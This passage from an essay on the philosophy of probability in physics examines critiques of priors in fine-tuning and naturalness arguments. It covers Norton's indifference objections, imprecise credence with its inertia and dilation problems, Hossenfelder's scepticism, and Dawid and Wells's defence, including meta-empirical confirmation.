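Norton's other argument uses the principle of indifference. Indifference about K gives equal support to the ranges from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Indifference about the square root of K gives equal support to the ranges of K from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 4. The ranges from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 4 therefore have equal support, although one contains the other. Norton gives up additivity and keeps the principle of indifference, which most people blame for results like this.

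If Norton is right, some well-known arguments turn a lack of evidence into a confident conclusion. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so the probability of there being nothing is 0. Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy. We have no evidence for any of the possible worlds, and listing more of them doesn't give us evidence. The same criticism applies to the claim that a life-permitting universe is improbable, if that claim rests only on a wide flat prior.

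Norton also criticises the doomsday argument. Suppose N people will ever live, and I have no reason to expect one place in the order of births rather than another, so I give each place a probability of 1/N. If I learn that I am roughly the 100 billionth person, this is ten times more probable if N is 200 billion than if it is 2 trillion, so I should now expect humanity to end sooner. Norton traces this result to additivity, the requirement that the N probabilities add up to 1. I only wanted to say that no place is favoured, but additivity makes each probability shrink as N grows. On his account, I learn only that N is at least 100 billion.

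Norton accepts probabilities where physical facts justify them, as in radioactive decay, but he thinks the mere existence of many universes does not justify them.

### How Bayesians can answer

A subjective Bayesian can reply that a low credence expresses an opinion, not what the evidence supports. Norton answers that such opinions can end up looking like knowledge. Suppose a parameter has infinitely many possible values, k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and someone arbitrarily gives k₁₃₅ a prior of 0.00095 and k₁₃₆ a prior of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out all the values except these two. The person is now 95% sure of k₁₃₅, although no evidence favoured it over k₁₃₆.

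The example is less damaging if the values have a natural order, because few people would choose a prior that drops by a factor of 19 between neighbours. A prior proportional to 1/k² would leave the two values almost equally probable. But if the numbering is arbitrary, smoothness from one value to the next has no meaning, and his criticism still applies.

A more serious problem for Norton is that his alternative can't yet replace a prior. His rule for learning from evidence applies only when both theories imply the evidence, and he acknowledges that he has no complete logic. Physicists need to compare, for example, a theory that allows a parameter to lie anywhere from 0.001 to 1 with a rival that predicts a value below 0.01. Norton's rule can't make this comparison, because only the rival implies that the value is small.

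One can also keep numbers but give up additivity. Norton's *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* uses Glenn Shafer's example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Shafer's method lets us assign 0.1 to life, 0.1 to no life, and leave the remaining 0.8 uncommitted.

Sahlén (2017), in *On Probability and Cosmology*, reaches a conclusion close to Norton's by a different argument. The constants of nature may depend on one another, or on the form of the laws, and we can't learn how from a single observable universe. He infers that we could multiply a theory's marginal likelihood by any factor without contradicting an observation, and proposes replacing probabilities with a more general way of rating theories. The worry about hidden connections is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to give up additivity. If two constants are connected in an unknown way, their joint probabilities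 still add up to 1, and a set of priors can represent our uncertainty about which joint distribution to use.

### Using a set of priors

Imprecise credence replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a definite prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem, and I believe only what all the members agree on. The calculations resemble a sensitivity analysis, but the whole set represents my beliefs, and I don't assume that one of its members is the correct prior.

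Take the theory whose parameter x lies between 0.001 and 1, and let the set contain every prior with a density proportional to x^(−s), for s from 0 to 1. The flat prior has s = 0 and the logarithmic prior has s = 1. The rival theory says that x must be below 0.01, and a measurement finds that it is. The Bayes factor for the rival is 1 divided by the probability that the original theory gave to such a value, which works out as

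$$B=1+10^{\,1-s}+100^{\,1-s}$$

| s | Probability of x below 0.01 | Bayes factor for the rival | Credence in the rival, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 111 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 14 | 93% |
| 1 | 33% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 1.01 | 50.3% |

With s between 0 and 1, my credence in the rival goes from exactly 50% to a range of 75% to 99%. The measurement favours the rival under every prior in the set, so I can safely believe that it does, but I can't say whether it does so by a factor of 3 or 111.

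The priors agree on the direction of the evidence only because the rival predicts a small x with certainty, and no prior can give the original theory a probability above 1. If the rival gave a small x a probability of only 50%, the Bayes factor would fall from 55 at s = 0 to 1.5 at s = 1, and any prior with s above about 1.2 would make the measurement evidence against the rival.

We could instead average over the set of priors. Equal weights for the flat and logarithmic priors would give a single Bayes factor of 5.8. But we would then have to choose the weights, which was Shackel's objection to averaging in Bertrand's problem.

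Norton thinks sets of priors only imitate ignorance. Every member still gives a wider range a higher probability, so no set treats a claim and its negation as symmetrically as his value I does. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the belief belongs to the set as a whole, and that it can come close to neutrality if we compare claims by a strict rule called interval dominance. Under this rule, we are more confident in A than in B only if the lowest probability any member gives A is above the highest any member gives B.

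However, interval dominance discards some comparisons that we should keep. With s from 0 to 1, the probability that x is below 0.01 ranges from 0.9% to 33%, and the probability that it is below 0.1 ranges from 9.9% to 67%. Because these ranges overlap, under the rule I am no more confident that x is below 0.1 than that it is below 0.01, even though every prior in the set makes the former more probable. Benétreau-Dupin concedes that the rule is often too demanding.

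### Sets that cannot learn

Someone who knows nothing about x might object to stopping at s = 1. But if s can be arbitrarily large, the Bayes factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. My credence in the rival after the measurement then ranges from just above 50% to 99%, and under some priors in the set the measurement barely changes my credence.

The problem gets worse if the set also contains every starting credence in the rival between 0 and 1. Even with the flat prior and its factor of 111, a starting credence of 0.1% rises to 10%, and one of 0.9% rises to 50%. Every possible final credence has a starting credence that leads to it, so the final credences still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

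Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes the same problem for a coin of unknown bias. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, we should be fairly sure that the coin is close to fair. But the set could include a prior equivalent to having already seen 13,000 heads and 1,000 tails. Under that prior, the probability of heads on the next toss only falls from 93% to 90%. Other priors are even less affected by the data, so a set that contains all of them never narrows.

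The philosopher James M. Joyce, who defends imprecise credence, accepts this result. He says, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," because learning requires some prior view of what the data would mean. He also mentions a possible way out: dropping priors that give extreme probabilities. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. For example, if we keep only priors whose initial probability of heads is between 5% and 95%, their probabilities of heads still cover that whole range after any number of tosses.

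Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails, but that doesn't work either, because 13,000 to 1,000 is the same ratio as 13 to 1. Limiting the total number of imagined tosses does work. If each prior is limited to 10, the initial probabilities of heads can still be anything between 0% and 100%, but after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, the updated probabilities all lie between 49.5% and 50.5%.

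So a set of priors can be very wide at first and still narrow as data come in, as long as none of its members responds too slowly to the data. The statistician Peter Walley recommended sets of this kind, which represent near-complete ignorance. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. In the x example, avoiding inertia means putting a limit on s.

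### Dilation

Learning something can also make an imprecise credence wider, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an example from Roger White. You know nothing about some claim X. White takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up.

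Before the toss, every member of your committee gave heads a probability of 1/2. Now that the coin has landed with "X" facing up, it shows heads if and only if X is true, so a member who gave X a probability of 0.2 must also give heads 0.2. The members' probabilities for X cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so your credence in heads now does too. If the coin had landed with "not X" facing up, the member who gave X 0.2 would give heads 0.8, and your credence would also have spread from 1/2 to the whole range.

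White objects that, before the toss, you already know your credence in heads will cover the whole range whatever you see. It seems you should therefore have that credence now, which is absurd for a fair coin.

Defenders reply that the update is reasonable for each prior in the set. A prior that gives X a probability of 0.2 will move its probability for heads from 1/2 to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, so the average is still 1/2. The two outcomes also leave you in different states, even though the range of probabilities for heads is the same. After "X", the priors that give X a low probability also give heads a low probability, while after "not X" they give heads a high one.

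This answers the charge of inconsistency. Dilation is still a drawback, because it undermines the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that, roughly, free information is always worth having. It seems less damaging than inertia, though, since the toss is evidence about heads for anyone who has a view about X.

### Imprecise credence applied to cosmology

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, uses sets of priors to block the doomsday argument and Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant. He uses the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which puts a prior proportional to 1/N on N, the total number of people who will ever be born. For the person born in place r, N then has density r/N² and a 95% probability of being at most 20r. For the 100 billionth person, that upper limit is 2 trillion people.

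Benétreau-Dupin replaces Gott's prior with a set of priors proportional to 1/N^γ, for every γ above 1. He says that the upper limit on N grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so that the set makes no prediction. This is a mistake. Under such a prior, the 95% limit is

$$N\le r\times 20^{1/\gamma}$$

which approaches Gott's 20r as γ approaches 1. With γ = 2 the limit is only 4.5r. Every prior in his set therefore predicts an end at least as early as Gott's does.

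His conclusion does hold for a different set of priors, those that are flat up to some largest total L. Each gives a 95% limit of r × (L/r)^0.95, which is about 500,000r when L is a million times r. This limit grows with L, so a set that includes every L gives no upper limit. Whether the doomsday argument works therefore depends on the choice of set.

For the cosmological constant, he uses a set of priors in which every value that allows life is favoured by some and not by others. Under interval dominance, such a set can prevent any observed value from supporting Weinberg's prediction. He defends this strict rule here because we have no good rival explanation to compare, and adds that looser rules would still weaken the support.

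But this set ignores Weinberg's reason for a flat prior, that any smooth distribution is nearly constant over so narrow a range. A more informative set would contain the priors that physical models suggest. With the priors from Garriga and Vilenkin's fields, for example, our credence in a vacuum energy no larger than ours would range from 6% to 64%. That credence is vague, but its range shows how much the result depends on the unknown field.

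### Who chooses the set?

Many supporters of imprecise credence think the set of priors should contain every prior compatible with what we know, and no others. Joyce argues for imprecision on the grounds that anyone who adopts a single precise prior assumes more than the evidence supports. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't leave out a prior merely because we dislike it.

Vallinder argues that this rule makes inertia almost universal. Before we have any evidence, hardly anything is ruled out, since we don't yet know any chances that would constrain our credences. The initial set therefore covers the whole range for every claim that could be either true or false, and much of our later evidence can't narrow it. He concludes that we must choose the initial set largely subjectively, which removes much of the advantage of using a set over subjectively choosing one prior.

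Other philosophers have looked for rules that would restrict the set. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) proposes requirements on the set as a whole instead of on each member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea of discarding members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. This would help with the coin, because a prior concentrated near 93% heads gave an extremely low probability to 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

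In the x example, however, judging priors by how well they predicted the data would favour those under which we learn least from it. With even odds between the theories, the total probability of a small x was 99.5% for a member with s = 3 and 50.5% for a member with the flat prior. The steep prior does better only because it already put most of its probability below 0.01. Choosing it for this success would use the same data twice, unless someone had a reason to expect small values before the measurement.

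A limit on s therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as Wells's argument that a sharp peak in a prior needs a physical explanation. That argument makes s = 20 hard to defend, but we can't use it to choose between a limit of 1 and a limit of 2. The measurement favours the rival by at least 3 to 1 if the limit is 1, but the guaranteed factor drops to 1.11 if the limit is 2.

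## Should one draw no probabilistic conclusions at all?

Someone who can't justify one prior, or the limits of a set of priors, could stop assigning probabilities to parameter values altogether. Hossenfelder recommends this for the constants of nature. She accepts fine-tuning arguments where scientists know the distribution, as they do for the distances between stars. But she thinks most of the numbers physicists call unnatural are not improbable in any quantifiable sense. Dawid and Wells call hers the most extreme sceptical position and defend a cautious use of probability against it.

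### Hossenfelder's case against probabilities

Physicists call a number without units natural if it is not much larger or smaller than 1, and they often defend their preference for such numbers by saying that others are improbable. Hossenfelder asks where the probabilities come from. If a parameter has a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero with a width of 1, typical values are around 1, and a value of 10⁻¹⁴ would be an astonishing coincidence. If the width is 10⁻¹⁴ instead, such tiny values are typical and a value of 1 would be astonishing. She concludes that the argument is circular, because choosing a width of 1 already assumes that numbers near 1 are probable.

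The objection that a width of 10⁻¹⁴ is itself fine-tuned is a claim about which widths are probable, so it needs a distribution over widths, and that distribution needs a justification too. According to Hossenfelder, the regress stops only if we declare some distribution to be better than the others. Physicists adopted naturalness to get rid of arbitrary choices, and this would be another one. The dispute over neutrino masses supports her argument. Simpson and colleagues put a prior on the width of their prior, and their critics then objected to that.

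*Lost in Math? (2019)*, a review of Hossenfelder's book on beauty in physics, describes a way to avoid the regress. Scientists often treat a distribution as a hypothesis and count an observation far out in its tail as evidence against it. We could test a width of 1 in the same way without first proving that it is correct. But each constant gives us only one value. A value of 10⁻¹⁴ would strongly favor a width of 10⁻¹⁴ over a width of 1, but countless other distributions would fit it too. We would be choosing among them after seeing the value.

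Hossenfelder's other main objection is that the distribution is useless for making predictions. To calculate what an experiment will show, a physicist needs the parameter's value, not the values it could have had. She would therefore use Occam's razor to discard the distribution. She also asks why physicists apply this reasoning only to numbers. General relativity assumes a particular kind of curved spacetime, and quantum mechanics assumes a particular kind of space of states, but nobody calculates how improbable those assumptions were. Physicists accept the assumptions because they work, and she thinks physicists should accept the measured constants for the same reason.

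She makes a similar complaint about Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant, which in her view replaces a guess about the value with a guess about its distribution. This is a little unfair to Weinberg, who had a physical reason for a flat prior over such a narrow range. But he did have to assume that a distribution existed.

Her criticism matters in practice because naturalness led many physicists to expect new particles at the LHC. She says it also helped motivate dozens of other experiments, at a cost of billions of dollars. She knows of only one successful prediction from naturalness, the charm quark, and counts three failures: the cosmological constant, the Higgs mass and a parameter of the strong force that could have any size up to about 1 but is zero or extremely small. The count could still change. For example, if physicists discover axions, the strong force parameter would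 no longer be a failure.

Some defenders of naturalness don't rely on probabilities. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics (2019)* argues that most of Hossenfelder's criticisms don't affect naturalness understood as the principle that low-energy physics should not depend on the details at high energies. Hossenfelder replies that physical processes at different energies are already independent in the way physicists need. We can calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing what the electrons in its atoms are doing. The Higgs mass is instead sensitive to changes in the parameters themselves, and no process in nature makes those changes. She accepts that this sensitivity exists but sees no reason to think that less sensitive theories are more likely to be correct.

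### Grinbaum's imagined frequencies

Alexei Grinbaum takes a more moderate position in *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?*. He calls the probabilities in these arguments "Gedankenfrequencies", after the German for "thought". A physicist imagines many worlds with different parameter values and counts how many resemble ours. The result depends on the range of values imagined, which is usually arbitrary. Grinbaum therefore thinks it is meaningless to say that a model tuned to 10% is closer to the truth than a quite different model tuned to 1%, unless both fit into a common parameter space.

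He points out that physicists have also changed their standards. About ten years after Barbieri and Giudice set their limit of 10, experiments had excluded so much of supersymmetry that the theory was acceptable only with a limit of 20, and physicists came to regard 20 as reasonable.

Grinbaum thinks a fine-tuning argument makes sense only as a bet on what physicists will learn later. The bet requires that current data can't distinguish between the available models, and that future experiments will show one of them to be right. It loses its meaning once someone has measured the parameter. Barnes's reply about old evidence applies to this claim, but Grinbaum's worry about the available models is harder to answer, because the correct theory may be one that nobody has thought of.

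He also gives three examples of coincidences. The Moon and the Sun have the same apparent size in the sky to within 2.5%. In Florida's certified result in the 2000 US presidential election, the Republicans had 2,912,790 votes and the Democrats 2,912,253, a difference of about 0.02%. And 987,654,321 divided by 123,456,789 is 8.00000007. Only the last has a deeper explanation. Eight times the smaller number, plus 9, is exactly the larger one, and a similar pattern holds in other number bases. The Florida result is a much closer match than the Moon and the Sun, but it is still a coincidence. So to judge whether a match has an explanation, we need to consider how plausible the possible explanations are, as well as how close the match is.

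Unlike Hossenfelder, Grinbaum thinks naturalness can help theorists choose which models to develop. He warns that this use has drawbacks too, because theorists abandoned simple models for being finely tuned and built more complicated ones that often turned out to be just as finely tuned.

### Credences about fixed numbers

Some of these objections seem to assume that a probability requires a random process. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, replies that the probabilities in fine-tuning arguments are credences, which don't require one.

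Fowlie concludes that Occam's razor doesn't apply to a prior, because the prior describes what we know and is not part of the theory. He gives the same answer to Wells, whose 2025 paper *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* treats some kind of random selection as a premise of every naturalness argument. In a passage Fowlie quotes, Wells says that if the parameters "are just so, there can be no discussion of improbable".

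Fowlie is right that we can have credences about a number that no random process selected. This answers the objection that we have only one set of laws and the objection based on Occam's razor. It doesn't answer the charge of circularity, because we still need a reason to prefer one distribution of credence to another. Profumo, who also wrote in 2026, accepts that part of Hossenfelder's argument in full and denies only that it makes naturalness empty.

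Fowlie's main example shows why the charge matters. He compares two simple theories of the Z boson's mass, M, which he rounds to 100 GeV. Each has one free parameter, μ. In the first theory M² = μ². In the second, quantum corrections add a huge term, so that

$$M^2=\Lambda^2-\mu^2$$

where Λ is 10¹⁸ GeV, and μ² has to cancel almost all of Λ². With the same logarithmic prior on μ in both theories, the Bayes factor is 10³² in favour of the theory without the correction. Fowlie attributes this factor to the relationship between μ and M, not to the choice of prior. But other priors give very different results, even when both theories share the same one.

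| Prior on μ in both theories | Bayes factor against the large correction |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10³² |
| Flat in μ | 10¹⁶ |
| Flat in μ² | 1 |

Fowlie correctly objects that priors like the last one make both theories equally bad at predicting the Z mass. If μ² has a flat prior from 0 to Λ², each theory assigns a probability of 10⁻³² to a Z mass of 100 GeV or less. But physicists usually blame the correction for the hierarchy problem, and under this prior the correction makes the theory no worse.

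His case is stronger against someone who changes the prior in only one theory. To bring the Bayes factor down from 10³² to 1, that person would have to make the logarithmic prior in the theory without the correction cover about 10³² times as many orders of magnitude as the prior in the other theory.

Hossenfelder had also objected that a theory without large corrections needs an additional assumption, such as a symmetry, and that the Bayes factor doesn't account for how implausible that assumption is. Fowlie agrees that this implausibility belongs in the prior odds. Someone who initially thought such theories 10³² times less plausible would end up at even odds. This is possible in principle, but few physicists would give a symmetry so little credence. If the assumption has a prior of 1%, it lowers the odds by a factor of about 100, which is tiny next to the Bayes factor of 10³² and matters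 far less than the choice of prior for μ.

### Dawid and Wells's four considerations

Dawid and Wells begin their defence with Bayes' theorem. To update our credence in a theory, we need P(E), the probability of the evidence averaged over all hypotheses, including known and unconceived rival theories. If we refuse to assign probabilities to the alternatives, P(E) is undefined, and the evidence can't significantly confirm anything.

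They then point out that each set of parameter values is a sub-theory, so a probability distribution over parameter space is one way of assigning such probabilities. They think it would be inconsistent to forbid dividing credence among these sub-theories, since a Bayesian already has to divide it among hypotheses.

Their other two considerations concern how much weight the result deserves. They say that, because of the measure problem, a naive translation of parameter space into probability can be a starting point but has "limited epistemic significance". It deserves more weight when physicists expect a deeper theory to explain how the parameter values came about. In string theory, for example, how the universe settled into one of the theory's possible states might determine them.

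An example from Fowlie shows how much physical knowledge can help in choosing a prior. He compares two laws for a falling object, one with constant acceleration and one with an extra term that lets the acceleration change. Four measurements favour the simpler law by about 120 to 1 if the prior on the extra term is wide, but favour neither law if the prior is concentrated very close to zero. Which prior is reasonable depends on the object and on what the term represents. We should expect large changes in acceleration if the object is a sheet of paper fluttering to the ground, but tiny ones if the term represents a change in the strength of gravity over time.

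We don't know how the constants got their values, whereas we do know how paper falls. An expectation about string theory is a credence with little evidence behind it, and Hossenfelder could call it another step in the regress. But it improves on a bare measure, because physicists may eventually work out what string theory implies about the constants.

### Does updating require a measure?

The argument from P(E) requires less than a full measure on parameter space. Suppose a theory with a prior of 10% predicts some result with certainty, and the result occurs. If we judge that the alternatives together gave the result a probability of at most 10%, our credence in the theory should rise to at least 53%, and if we judge that they gave it at most 1%, to at least 92%. We can make either judgment without a distribution over any theory's parameters.

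A theory with a free parameter requires more, but a rough judgment can still be enough. Suppose the theory whose new particles have a mass scale between 0.1 and 100 TeV starts at even odds with a rival that predicts none. If a search then excludes everything below 3 TeV, we need only the probability that it would have found the particles if the theory were true. Someone who puts this probability between 25% and 75% should end with a credence in the theory between 20% and 43%.

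Dawid and Wells themselves assigned half of supersymmetry's prior to split supersymmetry without deriving that figure from a measure on the masses.

So a Bayesian sceptic can reject both the flat and the logarithmic prior and still update, but can't avoid dividing credence within a theory. If the next search reaches 10 TeV and the one after that 50 TeV, each requires another judgment about how to divide that credence, consistent with the earlier ones. Together these judgments amount to a coarse distribution over the mass scale, and Norton would add that no evidence supports them.

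A sceptic who isn't a Bayesian doesn't even need to fill in P(E), because frequentists don't assign probabilities to theories. They can test each value of a parameter separately and report which values the data exclude. This is a consistent way to do physics, but it doesn't yield a credence in the theory as a whole.

### The price of scepticism

Wells objects that, on the sceptic's view, a theory loses no credibility until experiments have excluded all of its parameter values. In the example above, experiments could exclude every mass scale from 0.1 to 99 TeV and the theory would be as credible as before. Only finding the particles or excluding the remaining values too could change that. According to Dawid and Wells, a minority of physicists accept this conclusion and hold that the failed searches at the LHC should not lower anyone's belief in supersymmetry.

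The sceptic could try to avoid the problem by dividing the theory. Wells notes that we can often define a narrower theory that experiments can test completely. For example, experiments have ruled out a minimal supersymmetric theory, defined by physical ideas, that has light superpartners and a particular kind of grand unification. But we could also define a theory as "whatever part of supersymmetry the LHC can reach". Wells thinks that ruling this out means little, because its boundary depends on the machine and not on any physical idea.

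A sceptic who declines to draw probabilistic conclusions gives up a little less than Wells suggests. Under any prior that gives the excluded range some probability, failed searches lower the theory's credence relative to the rival that predicted no particles. The sceptic can therefore accept that the searches count against the theory without knowing by how much, but can't call the theory "almost ruled out", because that depends on the amount.

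Dawid and Wells describe a case in which physicists lost too much confidence in a theory after a failed search. In the early 1980s, theorists were confident that a new detector would see protons decay if grand unification was correct. In 1983 the Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven collaboration reported no decays, and enthusiasm for grand unified theories faded. Dawid and Wells say that the theorists had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their predictions, so the result should have lowered their confidence less. Confidence returned in the early 1990s, when precise measurements showed how well the force strengths converge if supersymmetry is assumed.

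A sceptic can reasonably cite this as a warning about judging how much of a theory an experiment has excluded. But physicists corrected the mistake by improving their calculations of what the theories allow. They can't correct a bad choice between a flat and a logarithmic prior this way unless a deeper theory determines which is right.

### Belief and reasons for pursuit

Wells grants that the sceptic can still prefer some theories for practical reasons. A theory may be easier to calculate with, suggest new experiments or connect different areas of physics. He particularly values diversity among theories, because theorists who all study similar ones may never propose the experiments that would reveal something different. Theories of extremely light dark matter, for instance, have led to new kinds of searches.

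Wells (2026), in *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics*, separates three questions about a theory. The first is whether at least one set of parameter values fits all the data, which scientists can usually agree on. The second, how much credence the theory deserves, is more subjective. He says that physicists' credence in supersymmetry has fallen on average since the LHC began taking data, although for many individuals it is as high as before. The third, whether the theory is worth pursuing, depends only partly on credence. A researcher might choose a less probable theory because it is easier to test or because fewer people are working on it.

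The sceptic can use this distinction to reply. The easiest LHC searches for superpartners are finished, so there may now be less reason to work on supersymmetry even if it is no less credible than before. This position is workable for a theorist deciding what to calculate next.

Refusing to draw probabilistic conclusions is harder to maintain when an experiment is expensive. Suppose that after the search below 3 TeV, governments consider a collider that could find new particles up to 10 TeV. If the theory is true and its mass scale lies between 3 and 100 TeV, the probability of a discovery is 34% with a logarithmic prior and 7% with a flat one. Whether the search justifies the collider's cost depends on which figure is closer to the truth. A sceptic could support the collider for measurements it would make whether or not it found new particles, such as those of the Higgs boson's properties,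 but the search would then not be a reason to build it.

Hossenfelder faces the same problem when she criticises physicists for spending money on "unpromising theories". If she means that the theories are unlikely to be right, she is making a probabilistic judgment, with her list of one success and three failures as evidence. She could mean only that the theories address ill-defined problems, which would fit her advice to work on well-defined ones. That claim requires no probabilities, but it also gives no reason to expect the experiments to find nothing.

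### Credence without direct tests

Dawid goes much further than most defenders of probabilistic reasoning. He argues that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory such as string theory before any experiment has confirmed its predictions. The support comes from facts about the research process, and he calls it meta-empirical confirmation. (He previously called it non-empirical confirmation.)

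In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid uses three arguments to support the claim that few possible theories could solve a given problem. If so, the known theory is more likely to be right. The no-alternatives argument applies when scientists have searched hard for other solutions and found none. The argument from unexpected explanatory coherence applies when a theory designed to explain one thing turns out to explain another. The meta-inductive argument applies when similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed once scientists could test them.

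To see how the no-alternatives argument works, suppose physicists think there is a 20% chance that a theory is the only possible solution to a problem, in which case it is correct. If other solutions exist, they give the theory a 20% chance of being correct. Their credence in the theory is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. After a long search, they find no alternatives. Their credence should rise to 47% if such a search would miss existing alternatives half the time, but only to 37% if it would miss them 95% of the time.

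The argument therefore depends on how good physicists are at finding alternatives. The past success of similar theories is evidence that they are good at it, because theories would often have failed their tests if physicists had regularly overlooked better ones. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment (2023)* calls unconceived alternatives the obvious weakness of the no-alternatives argument and quotes De Baerdemaeker and Dawid's requirement that at least two of the three arguments be used together.

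*No alternative to proliferation (2017)* objects that careful scientists rarely claim there is no alternative to a theory. They usually say that it is the best of the alternatives, or the only one left. The paper also considers the history needed for the meta-inductive argument extremely difficult to do properly. One difficulty is that the record of success depends on which past theories we count as similar. For example, many physicists expected the LHC to find superpartners, so the failed searches look like evidence against trusting such expectations. But theorists had also proposed other solutions to the hierarchy problem, so a defender of Dawid could say that supersymmetry never had the support of a no-alternatives argument and doesn't belong in the record.

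It also matters what we count as an alternative. Wells points out that infinitely many theories fit all the data in particle physics, since we can always add terms to the Standard Model whose effects are too small to detect. "No alternatives" can therefore only mean that no other known theory solves a particular problem, such as combining gravity with quantum mechanics.

Many theories would not qualify even with a well-chosen problem. *The burden of Fundamentality (2026)* considers superdeterminism, the idea that the results of quantum experiments and the experimenters' choices of what to measure have a common origin in the past. It suggests that supporters could try to defend this idea with a no-alternatives argument, but concludes that superdeterminism is far from the only viable path to a fundamental theory.

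Meta-empirical confirmation doesn't require a measure on the values of constants, but it does require a prior for how many alternative theories exist. No known process supplies that prior either, and the 20% in the example is as much a choice as a flat prior is. Dawid does have one advantage over someone choosing a prior for α, who has only one value to go on. The history of physics includes many theories whose success or failure we know, so it can provide some evidence about how often physicists miss alternatives.

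Physicists could not have used this kind of support to predict what the LHC would find. As Dawid and Wells explain, string theory implies supersymmetry, so confidence in string theory is a reason for confidence in supersymmetry. But string theory does not seem to favour superpartners light enough for a collider to produce.
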